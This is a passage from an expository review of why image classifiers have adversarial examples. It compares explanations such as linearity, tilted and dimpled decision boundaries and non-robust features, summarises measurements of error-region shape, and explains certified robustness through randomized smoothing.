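Sutton and colleagues also identify a case where the paradox disappears. Suppose each class fills half of a ball, and the flat faces of the two halves touch at the decision boundary. In d dimensions, most points lie within about 1/√d of the shared face. The component of the noise perpendicular to that face is about the same size, so the chance that noise pushes a point across the boundary doesn't shrink to zero as d grows. If a fixed gap separates the halves, that chance falls exponentially with d. Even a small gap between the data and the boundary is therefore enough for random testing to miss the vulnerability.

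Training on random noise should also do little to move a flat boundary, since the noise rarely pushes an image towards it. In Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiments, a network trained with either 0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, and one trained with noise spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 misclassified 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

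### Linearity alone doesn't put the boundary nearby

Tanay and Griffin accept that a close, flat boundary would explain the facts, but they don't think linearity explains why the boundary is close. They point out that the score also grows with the number of entries. If doubling the size of the image doubles both the attacker's shift and the score, the larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

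To test this, they enlarged the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the plane that separates two classes with the widest gap, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each change by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 in both cases, so having about fifty times as many dimensions did not make the digits easier to attack.

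But the enlarged digits are a special case, because their extra pixels mostly repeat the old ones. The evidence for the right class therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the extra pixels carried unrelated detail, their contributions to the score would partly cancel, and the score would grow more like √n while the attacker's shift still grew like n. Larger images would then be easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin's objection shows that Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion depends on an assumption about the data that they did not state.

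Their next example holds without that qualification. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it has no adversarial examples.

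Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the attacks on linear digit classifiers are the same phenomenon as those on deep networks. The changes to the 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the changes that fool a deep network on photographs are invisible and look like random noise.

High-dimensional geometry can put the boundary close to the data even for the best possible classifier. Sutton and colleagues draw two classes from balls of radius 1 with slightly different centres. In two dimensions, balls with centres 0.1 apart overlap almost completely. In 3,072 dimensions, though, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so by their formula a boundary halfway between the centres classifies at least 98.9% of evenly spread points correctly. The typical point is only about 0.05 from this boundary, while two random points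 of the same class are about 1.4 apart.

Photographs probably do not resemble these balls. People tell cats from dogs by differences that only a large change to the image would remove, so a classifier with a much more distant boundary should be possible. Something about training must therefore give networks a closer one.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. As an analogy, two clusters of points lie on a table, and a vertical wall halfway between them is the boundary. If the wall leans far over but still meets the table along the same line, every point keeps its label. But the wall now passes just above one cluster, and its extension under the table passes just below the other, so a short vertical move takes a point from either cluster across the boundary.

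They calculated how few labels such a tilt can change. Suppose the data's vertical variance is a millionth of its horizontal variance. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but leaves a typical point at about 16% of its former distance from the boundary. As the tilt approaches 90 degrees, that distance approaches zero.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting. In their black-and-white example, they replaced 5% of the images with noise, so that no general rule could classify every image correctly. An SVM that tolerated some mistakes kept its boundary within 3 degrees of the best position. An SVM that had to fit every training image tilted its boundary by 87 degrees, toward a direction that happened to separate the noise images. Its adversarial perturbations were faint and looked like random noise, much like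 those of deep networks, although the classifier was linear. As in Hao and Zhang's linear regression, memorizing bad data caused harm without creating any islands.

Tanay and Griffin got similar results with images of 3s and 7s. They varied the SVM's regularization, the penalty that discourages it from fitting every training point, and compared each boundary with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which chooses the class whose average image is closer. The angle between the two boundaries was about 4 degrees with strong regularization and about 83 degrees with weak regularization. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. The overfitted boundaries tilted towards directions in which the digits vary little, but never towards those in which they don't vary at all, because tilting that way can't improve the fit.

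Tanay and Griffin found that regularization, which should help if overfitting is the cause, failed even for linear classifiers after whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction of the data to have equal variance. The regularized SVM then classified new digits better than before, but its boundary was at 90 degrees to the nearest-centroid boundary, and changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. Deep networks also transform their inputs before classifying them, so a penalty on their weights may not control distances between images. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that deep networks overfit by tilting their boundaries, and they admit that they don't know how to regularize such networks effectively.

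### Dimples around the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) also place the boundary close to the data in directions where images hardly vary, but they don't attribute this to overfitting. They assume that natural images lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, with 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the space of all images. Networks only have to classify images correctly on this surface, so they can use the other directions freely.

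In this model, the boundary starts in a random position. Any image on the wrong side pulls it closer, and within a few passes through the data it lies almost flat against the whole image surface. In the second phase of training, the network bends the boundary slightly, down below images of one class and up above images of the other. These shallow dimples are easier to make than a boundary that winds between the two classes. But they leave every image close to the boundary in a direction perpendicular to the surface, and moving a cat image in that direction doesn't make it look more like anything else. This would explain why adversarial changes resemble random noise. In this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

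Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. The networks used the extra direction even though the data didn't vary in it. Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs never used such directions, which suggests that the random starting position of a network's boundary matters.

For a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes of training and then fluctuated. But they acknowledge that it was already quite small before training, as one would expect in high dimensions. The early fall is therefore weak evidence that the boundary moves towards the image surface and takes its shape.

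They also estimated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split adversarial changes into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label. The part along the surface barely affected the scores, but it looked meaningful. In one case, it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2. An attack restricted to the surface needed much larger changes.

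Some of this would happen with any flat boundary. If the image surface had 300 dimensions out of 3,072, the perpendicular part of a random change would be about 95% as long as the whole change. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, an attack restricted to 300 random directions would need to be about three times as long as an unrestricted one. The measurements have to go well beyond these figures to support the dimples in particular. It is harder to explain by chance why the part along the surface looks meaningful, although an autoencoder trained on natural images can produce few changes that don't look natural.

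### Fooling several networks with one change

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this the best reason to reject the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets. They ask why several highly nonlinear networks, each with more than enough capacity to fit its data in its own way, would make the same mistakes at the same unusual points.

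"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Because that classifier generalizes, its weights come out much the same whichever images it trains on, so a change that aligns with one network's weights also aligns with another's. To test this, the researchers made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time.

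The difference between the two figures fits the linear account. The second figure is high for a model that is supposed to be so different, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. The high figure might equally come from the digits, since a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0 to almost any classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every error that transfers.

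A flat boundary explains a detail of Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results that islands don't. Changes just large enough to fool one network rarely fooled another that had trained on different images, but longer changes in the same directions often did. Suppose two networks have flat boundaries at the same distance from an image, at 45 degrees to each other. The shortest change that crosses the first boundary doesn't reach the second, but a change a little over 1.4 times as long in the same direction crosses both.

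Transfer between images has a similar explanation. In Sutton and colleagues' model of two balls, most points of a class lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary, so a change that pushes one point across also pushes most of the others across. Their formula implies that in 3,072 dimensions, a change that pushes one point, drawn uniformly at random, at least 0.1 past the boundary would also push at least 95% of its class across. Researchers have also found such "universal" changes for real networks.

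The accounts of why the boundary is close have more trouble explaining transfer. If a network's boundary tilts to fit particular bad images, the boundaries of networks trained on different images should tilt differently. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model. They hope the shape of the image surface, which all networks share, will help explain it.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

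Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial changes transfer because they contain real information about the classes. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value, multiplied by the correct label, is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst small change to every image. A useful feature that isn't robust still helps a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people don't see. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

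Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real data. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and picked another class, such as "cat". They made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the image as a cat, and they relabelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, which then looked entirely mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images achieved good accuracy on unaltered images with their correct labels.

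One version of the experiment used randomly chosen new classes, so an image's visible content had almost no connection with its label. Another gave every class a fixed replacement, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. A network that had learned to label anything resembling a dog as "cat" would fail on ordinary images. The new network did not, so it must have learned something from the small changes that also distinguishes real cats from other animals.

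This is strong evidence against accidental pockets, at least for the adversarial examples that a standard attack finds. If the changes had only moved each image into a flaw peculiar to the first network, the second network would have learned nothing about cats from them. The result also counts against overfitting as the main cause, since patterns that a network picked up by chance from its training images wouldn't help it classify new ones.

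In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features instead. For each training image, they searched for a new image that produced nearly the same activations just before the last layer of an adversarially trained network. They started each search from an unrelated image, so that features the robust network ignored would have no connection with the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them was accurate but almost never robust to attack. Ordinary training can therefore produce a more robust classifier when the data contain fewer fragile features, which would be surprising if training always filled the space around images with spikes.

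Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelled images geometrically. In their two-class example, images of cats and dogs lie at height zero, and points above a network's boundary count as cats. The first network's boundary passes slightly below the cats, at −ε, and slightly above the dogs, at +ε. The attack moves cats down to −2ε, where they are relabelled as dogs, and dogs up to +2ε, where they are relabelled as cats. The second network has to put its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. If it also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary lies at −ε near the original cats and at +ε near the original dogs, where the first network's boundary was. Shamir and colleagues say that this needn't contradict the explanation in terms of features. Their explanation depends on their claim that the second network's boundary first settles close to the altered images.

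Not every adversarial example carries useful information. Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that these examples don't exploit fragile but useful features, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. They maintain that fragile but useful features are enough to make ordinary networks vulnerable, but don't claim these are the only cause.

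Nakkiran's examples show that networks have errors of their own close to ordinary images, as the pocket hypothesis requires, but not that the regions containing those errors are thin. A network's boundary could be flat but tilted in a direction that no other network's boundary shares. The adversarial examples beyond it would then fail to transfer even if they filled half of the space.

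## What measurements show about the shape of error regions

Ford and colleagues use random noise to test whether error regions are thin. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image that a classifier labels correctly, and measure the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. For μ = 1%, this limit is 2.33σ. The median distance equals the limit when the boundary is flat.

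This result is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is related to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. Among all regions that the noise hits with probability μ, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. The expansion moves the half-space's boundary ε closer to the image, which raises the probability from μ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). For any error region, at least this share of noisy copies therefore lies within ε of an error, and this lower bound reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes other work that applies the same kind of reasoning to the distribution of the images themselves to prove that some vulnerability is unavoidable.

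If the errors formed thin spikes, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error would be far below the limit. Suppose the errors form parallel rods with a radius of 0.056σ, spaced σ apart in a square grid. Noise still lands in them 1% of the time, but the median distance is only 0.34σ, about a seventh of the distance for a flat boundary.

A small shortfall is much weaker evidence that an error region is thin. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within about 57σ of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies land in the error region, and the typical copy is about 1.65σ from it. That median distance is 30% below the limit of 2.33σ, although the region is not thin. This example also shows why the theorem covers noisy copies and not the clean image. The clean image is about 57σ from the nearest error, far more than 2.33σ, even though 1% of its noisy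 copies are misclassified.

No theorem limits the distance from the clean image to the error region, but comparing it with the distance to a flat boundary with the same error rate can still reveal a spike. For example, the bar with 20 narrow directions begins σ from the clean image, while the flat boundary would be 3.8σ away.

### Real networks and the flat limit

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one trained ordinarily, one on noisy images and one adversarially) and two ImageNet networks (one trained ordinarily and one on noisy images). For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran a 200-step gradient attack on each, and took the median distance to the errors the attack found. For all five networks, the medians were close to the theoretical maximum.

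For each clean image, they then found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, that distance was close to 2.33σ, as a flat boundary would predict. Both special kinds of training increased σ and the distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, but its errors were farther away than predicted, whereas spikes would bring them closer.

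Both comparisons are limited by the attack, which can miss a spike. The measured distance is then too long, and the region looks flatter than it is. Still, the adversarial examples that need explaining are mostly the ones such attacks find, and those lie at roughly the distance expected for a flat boundary.

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In a CIFAR-10 slice with σ = 0.04, they calculated that a flat boundary would be 0.081 away, though the error rate they give, 0.21%, implies 0.115. The attack found an error at 0.159, farther away than either figure. In an ImageNet slice through a photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". At that rate, a flat boundary would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, about a quarter closer. In both slices the error region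 looks like a half-space.

An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error much closer to the panda image, at a distance of 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of noisy copies would fall beyond it. The indri region is the best candidate for a spike in Ford and colleagues' paper, but they don't report how many noisy copies the network labelled "indri". If the share is far below 38%, the region narrows or curves away from the image.

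Another CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues suggests that the noisy copies a network gets wrong tend to fall in one broad error region. With σ = 0.05, a typical noisy copy is about 2.8 from the image. They averaged many noisy copies that the network got wrong, which cancels most of the random sideways movement. The average was only 0.33 from the image, and the network still got it wrong. If the errors had been in separate spikes pointing in different directions, the network would probably have labelled the average correctly.

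Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise from 62.8% to 81.8%, even though it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. This is further evidence against spikes that noise never enters, since removing them shouldn't improve accuracy on noisy images. On MNIST, however, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small ℓ∞ changes but was less accurate than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% versus 96.9%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

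### Islands and connecting paths

Islands around mislabelled training points would be cut off from the rest of the region with the same label. To look for such pieces, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, searched for paths between images that a network gives the same label. They started with a straight line between two such images. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint back into the region with the smallest change they could find and repeated the procedure on each half.

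The experiment used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary. In the second, one was an adversarial example, such as a picture of something else that the network labelled "puma". In the third, one was random noise altered to get the same label. The search found connecting paths in all three settings, and on average they were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. An adversarial "puma" is therefore in the same connected region as the real pumas.

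This is good evidence against isolated pockets but not much evidence for or against spikes, because a spike that grows out of the puma region is also connected to it. Even a nearly straight path could run through narrow passages, because each repair to the path is itself a small adversarial change. Fawzi and colleagues also found that the regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more images kept it much less often.

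Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the search from paths to surfaces. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of images that all kept the label. They filled all 6,000 loops on six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, whereas most of these studies used convolutional networks. They checked the surfaces at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, they filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for randomly initialized ones.

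Swaminathan and Akgün conclude that a classifier can be easy to attack without having fragmented regions. But their result doesn't rule out small islands of error inside a region. In three or more dimensions, the surface used to fill a loop can bend around a ball-shaped island, so the loop can still be filled.

### Counting the directions that lead to errors

Counting the perpendicular directions that lead from an image to an error measures width more directly. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did this for MNIST digits in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, with changes of ℓ2 length up to 5. They chose directions that were perpendicular to each other and all at the same angle to the gradient. For a fully connected network, an average of 44 directions per image led to errors, and for the most vulnerable images more than 200 did.

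A flat boundary can produce such a count. If the boundary is at distance ρ, a change of length ε reaches it when the change's direction has a component of at least ρ/ε along the shortest path to the boundary. For mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, the squares of these components add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/ρ)² of the directions can reach the boundary. With ε = 5, a flat boundary 0.75 away would give 44. The count depends on both the distance to the boundary and the width of the error region.

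Random mixtures of the directions give a better measure of width. Tramèr and colleagues drew random changes of length 5 from the space that the directions span, and 99% of them fooled the network. For a convolutional network, they found 15 directions on average, and 80% of the random changes succeeded. If the mixtures used only positive weights, all of them would have succeeded with a flat boundary, so the convolutional network's boundary seems to bend away in places. But a region that contains 80% of such mixtures isn't narrow in those directions. A length of 5 is about three times the average that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their MNIST network, so these results describe the region some way past the point nearest the original input.

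Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from a test image but only 0.32 from a second network's boundary. This adds to the evidence from transfer that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used a stricter method on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest change that fools the network, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions in the space these changes span.

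The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, with most of the growth in the first few. In the ordinary network, people still couldn't see the change in the fiftieth direction. The boundary usually stayed close between the chosen directions too, but in a few cases it was much farther away. Two networks of different sizes and accuracies gave similar results. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions.

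The result is also evidence against a perfectly flat boundary. Once a search has taken the direction straight towards a plane, every remaining direction runs parallel to the plane and never reaches it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine such planes around an image, so an exact search would find at most nine directions. Finding 50 means that the errors partly surround the image. The distances between the chosen directions are less certain, because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. In the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the random directions had such a point.

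### How much the boundary curves

Curvature measures how quickly the boundary bends away from a plane. Fawzi and colleagues computed it for two CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. The curvature was close to zero in most directions and substantial in a few. Those few directions were much the same across images. Their curvature also tended to be negative, which *Persistent Classification* interprets as a sign that the regions are far from convex. Where the curvature is negative, the error region bulges towards the image.

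An error region can be flat in most directions and still be a spike, since the bar in the earlier example was narrow in only 20 of 3,071 directions. The effect of noise depends on the sum of the curvatures. Noise moves a copy sideways by about σ in each direction along the boundary. In a direction with curvature κ, the boundary bends by about ½κσ² over that distance, so in total it recedes by about ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures. A few strongly curved directions can therefore keep noisy copies out of the region as well as many slightly curved ones can, but only strong curvature makes the region narrow.

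Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 shared directions along which the decision boundary curves most and measured how much of each adversarial change lay within them. For one network, the part within them was 64% as long as the whole change, compared with 25% for random noise. Noise confined to these directions also changed labels far more often than noise of the same length outside them. The same would be true of a flat boundary if 64% of the length of the shortest path to it lay within the 200 directions, because noise confined to them would move an image about three times as far towards the boundary as noise outside them. The experiment therefore shows where the networks are vulnerable, but not that the error regions there are narrow.

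Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured, and in ordinary networks the average tended to be negative. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, and it affected the curvature much more than the network's design or its accuracy on test images did.

### Adding noise to the wrong answers

Adding noise to an adversarial example tests the shape of the error region from the inside. About half of the noisy copies should return to the original label if the attack stops just past a flat boundary, but nearly all of them should if the example is at the tip of a spike.

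In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) randomly perturbed each adversarial example 100 times and took a majority vote of the classifier's labels for the copies. For attacks that minimized the change to the image, the vote restored the right label for 71% of CIFAR-10 images and 95% of MNIST digits. In the examples they plotted, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. So the error region curves away from the original image at the point nearest to it.

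But the error region widens quickly. Warren He and colleagues designed an attack called OptMargin, which searches for a change that keeps the image misclassified even if it is then moved a set distance in any of 19 random perpendicular directions. Against these examples, a majority vote over noisy copies of the image was right for only 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of MNIST digits. For CIFAR-10, the noise added to each copy was about 2.6 times as long as the adversarial change, yet most copies were still misclassified.

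The extra distortion OptMargin requires gives a rough measure of the region's shape. If the boundary is flat, the attack has to go only far enough past it to outweigh the worst of the 19 random moves. For CIFAR-10, where pixels run from 0 to 255, this should raise the average distortion from 0.82 to about 1.09, and the measured average was 1.13. For MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, it should raise the average distortion from 0.073 to about 0.093, but the measured average was 0.158. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the flat-boundary prediction, while the MNIST regions must narrow or curve away considerably.

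He and colleagues also measured each point's distance to the boundary in 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST. OptMargin examples were generally closer to a boundary than ordinary images were. A small network trained on such measurements distinguished the two with 90.4% accuracy. Error regions don't have to be narrow to produce this result, because any point that has only just crossed a boundary is close to it.

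*Persistent Classification* also uses noise around adversarial examples. It defines a point's persistence as the highest noise level up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the point's label. If the only nearby boundary is flat and lies at distance r, the persistence is about 1.9r. The table shows averages for some of the networks, and its numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Network | Ordinary images | Adversarial examples |
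|---|---|---|
| FC10-0 (MNIST, one layer, strong regularization) | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| FC100-100-10 (MNIST, two hidden layers) | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| C-512 (MNIST, convolutional) | 0.79 | 0.093 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet, convolutional) | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

FC100-100-10 has the same design as the network for which Szegedy and colleagues proposed pockets, and its adversarial examples are almost as stable as ordinary digits. Those of the convolutional networks are much less stable, but low persistence alone doesn't prove that a region is narrow. For C-512, a flat boundary would give the measured persistence of 0.093 if the attack stopped about 0.05 past it, less than 2% of the length of the average change. An attack that looks for the smallest change might well stop there.

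The study therefore followed a straight line from a picture of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", another bird. Persistence dropped sharply where the label changed. Points equally far on either side of a flat boundary would have the same persistence, so the drop suggests that the boundary curves in favour of the original class. Part of the drop may instead come from ImageNet having 1,000 classes, because persistence falls whenever noise changes the label, even from one wrong label to another. When noise was added to the adversarial goldfinch, the right label came back only over a short range of noise levels before other labels replaced it.

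### Results for the three conditions

The table compares these results with the three conditions for a thin spike. A dash means the result has little bearing on the condition.

| Result | Close | Rarely hit | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, noise test | Supports | Supports, at about the rate for a flat boundary | Contradicts, with "indri" a possible exception |
| Fawzi and colleagues, paths | – | – | Contradicts islands, but not spikes |
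| Fawzi and colleagues, curvature | – | – | Contradicts in most directions, leaves a few open |
| Swaminathan and Akgün, filled loops | – | – | – |
| Tramèr and colleagues, directions | Weakly supports, since the changes are large | Supports | Contradicts |
| Paiton and colleagues, directions | Supports | – | Contradicts in up to 50 directions |
| He and colleagues, noise around errors | Supports | – | Supports at the nearest point, contradicts farther in for CIFAR-10 |
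| *Persistent Classification*, persistence | Supports | Supports | Weakly supports for convolutional networks, contradicts for the smallest |

The results on narrowness are compatible if the typical error region is a blunt bulge. Near its tip, the boundary curves away on most sides, so noise around a minimal adversarial example usually restores the right label. A little farther in, the region is wide enough that noise much larger than the adversarial change stays inside it. Such a bulge would also look almost flat in Ford and colleagues' test. Convolutional networks on MNIST fit this description least well, because their error regions seem to stay narrow farther in.

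## Smoothing by averaging over random noise

The OptMargin attack, by He and colleagues, defeated a simple majority vote over randomly perturbed copies of an image. Randomized smoothing also takes a vote, but over copies with Gaussian noise added, which makes a guarantee possible. A theorem gives a certified radius, based on the size of the majority, within which no change to the input can alter the outcome.

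Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the theorem in its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Two other groups had already proved guarantees for the same procedure, but their guarantees covered shorter distances than they could have.

The method starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and a noise level σ. A label's vote share at an input is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a noisy copy of the input. The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the largest vote share, so the vote shares act as its scores. Vote shares change gradually even across the base classifier's decision boundary, where its label changes abruptly, because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies.

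### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure for certifying an image has four steps:

1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that holds with 99.9% probability.
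4. If the lower bound is above one half, output the label with a certified radius of σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the candidate label was chosen for winning the first sample, where its vote share may have been high by chance. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 new copies get the candidate label. The lower bound on the vote share is then about 98.9%, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.14. If the true share were known to be exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.16.

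A user who wants only a label can skip the certificate and use far fewer noisy copies of the input. The procedure then compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains unless a gap that large would be unlikely by chance.

### Why the radius holds

Let pA be the vote share of the winning label and pB the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier keeps its label under every change with an ℓ2 length below

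R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The four-step procedure uses this shorter form even when there are more classes, treating all votes against the winning class as votes for a single other class. This can reduce the radius. With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives 1.06σ and the shorter one gives 0.84σ. In practice the reduction is usually small, because most of the votes against the winning class go to one other class.

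The proof for two classes works by finding the base classifier for which the guarantee would fail at the smallest change to the image. Suppose an attacker changes the image by a vector of length r. The noisy copies now form a cloud around the new image. The ratio of a point's probability in the new cloud to its probability in the old one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the change, and it grows exponentially with that distance.

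The vote at the original image determines that a share 1 − pA of the old cloud is in the error region, but not where those errors are. They reduce the correct label's share at the new position the most when they lie where the ratio is highest, which is everywhere beyond a plane perpendicular to the change and σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image. The correct label's share at the new position is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any other arrangement of the errors leaves the correct label with at least as large a share, so the worst possible base classifier is one with a flat boundary.

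With more than two classes, the worst case has two parallel planes as decision boundaries. The top class's share of the votes falls and the runner-up's rises as fast as possible, until the two are equal at distance R.

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same radius from a limit on slope. They proved that if p is a label's vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. Since Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, a label's share can't drop from 0.977 to 0.5 in a distance of less than 2σ.

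Their proof bounds how fast a label's vote share can rise as the input moves in a given direction. The rate depends on how far, on average, the copies with that label lie in that direction. For a given share p, this average is largest when the label covers exactly the copies that lie furthest in that direction, which again makes its region a half-space. Φ⁻¹(p) then rises by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance, and in every other case it rises more slowly.

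Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit of about 0.8/σ on the slope of the vote share itself, but it can't certify a radius of more than about 0.63σ, even if the vote is unanimous. Transforming the share by Φ⁻¹ gives a much stronger limit because it accounts for how slowly a share close to 1 must fall at first.

Randomized smoothing thus makes a classifier smooth in an exact sense. The limit of 1/σ holds for every base classifier, however jagged its decision regions, and in any number of dimensions.

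R is the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues show that, for any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original image, but its smoothed version gives the changed image a different label. This base classifier is the one with flat boundaries from the proof.

For a particular base classifier, however, the certified radius can be far too cautious. Suppose the base classifier is wrong only in a flat slab centred on the input, which extends 0.66σ to either side in one direction and is unbounded in all others. About 49% of noisy copies of the input land in the slab, and the share is no higher for any other input. The smoothed classifier is therefore right everywhere, but the formula gives a certified radius of only 0.025σ.

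### What averaging does to three error regions

The narrow bar from the section on thin spikes begins at distance σ from the input and extends σ to either side in 20 directions. The table compares it with a bar three times as wide and with a flat boundary at the same distance. There are two classes, and the base classifier is right everywhere outside the error region.

| Error region of the base classifier | Noisy copies inside | Certified radius | Actual distance to an error after smoothing |
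|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bar, σ to either side | 0.008% | 3.8σ | No errors left |
| Wider bar, 3σ to either side | 15.0% | 1.04σ | 1.07σ |
| Everything beyond a plane | 15.9% | σ | σ |

Smoothing eliminates the narrow bar. Even if an attacker moved the input far along the middle of the bar, a noisy copy would be misclassified only if it stayed within σ of the middle in all 20 narrow directions. Only 0.05% of copies would, so the vote would still be right. As with the slab, the certified radius of 3.8σ understates the robustness, because the vote share at the original input doesn't show the shape of the error region.

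Inside the wider bar, the noise rarely pushes a copy past the sides. Deep inside, 95% of noisy copies are misclassified, so the bar remains after smoothing. Its tip moves back by only 7% of σ.

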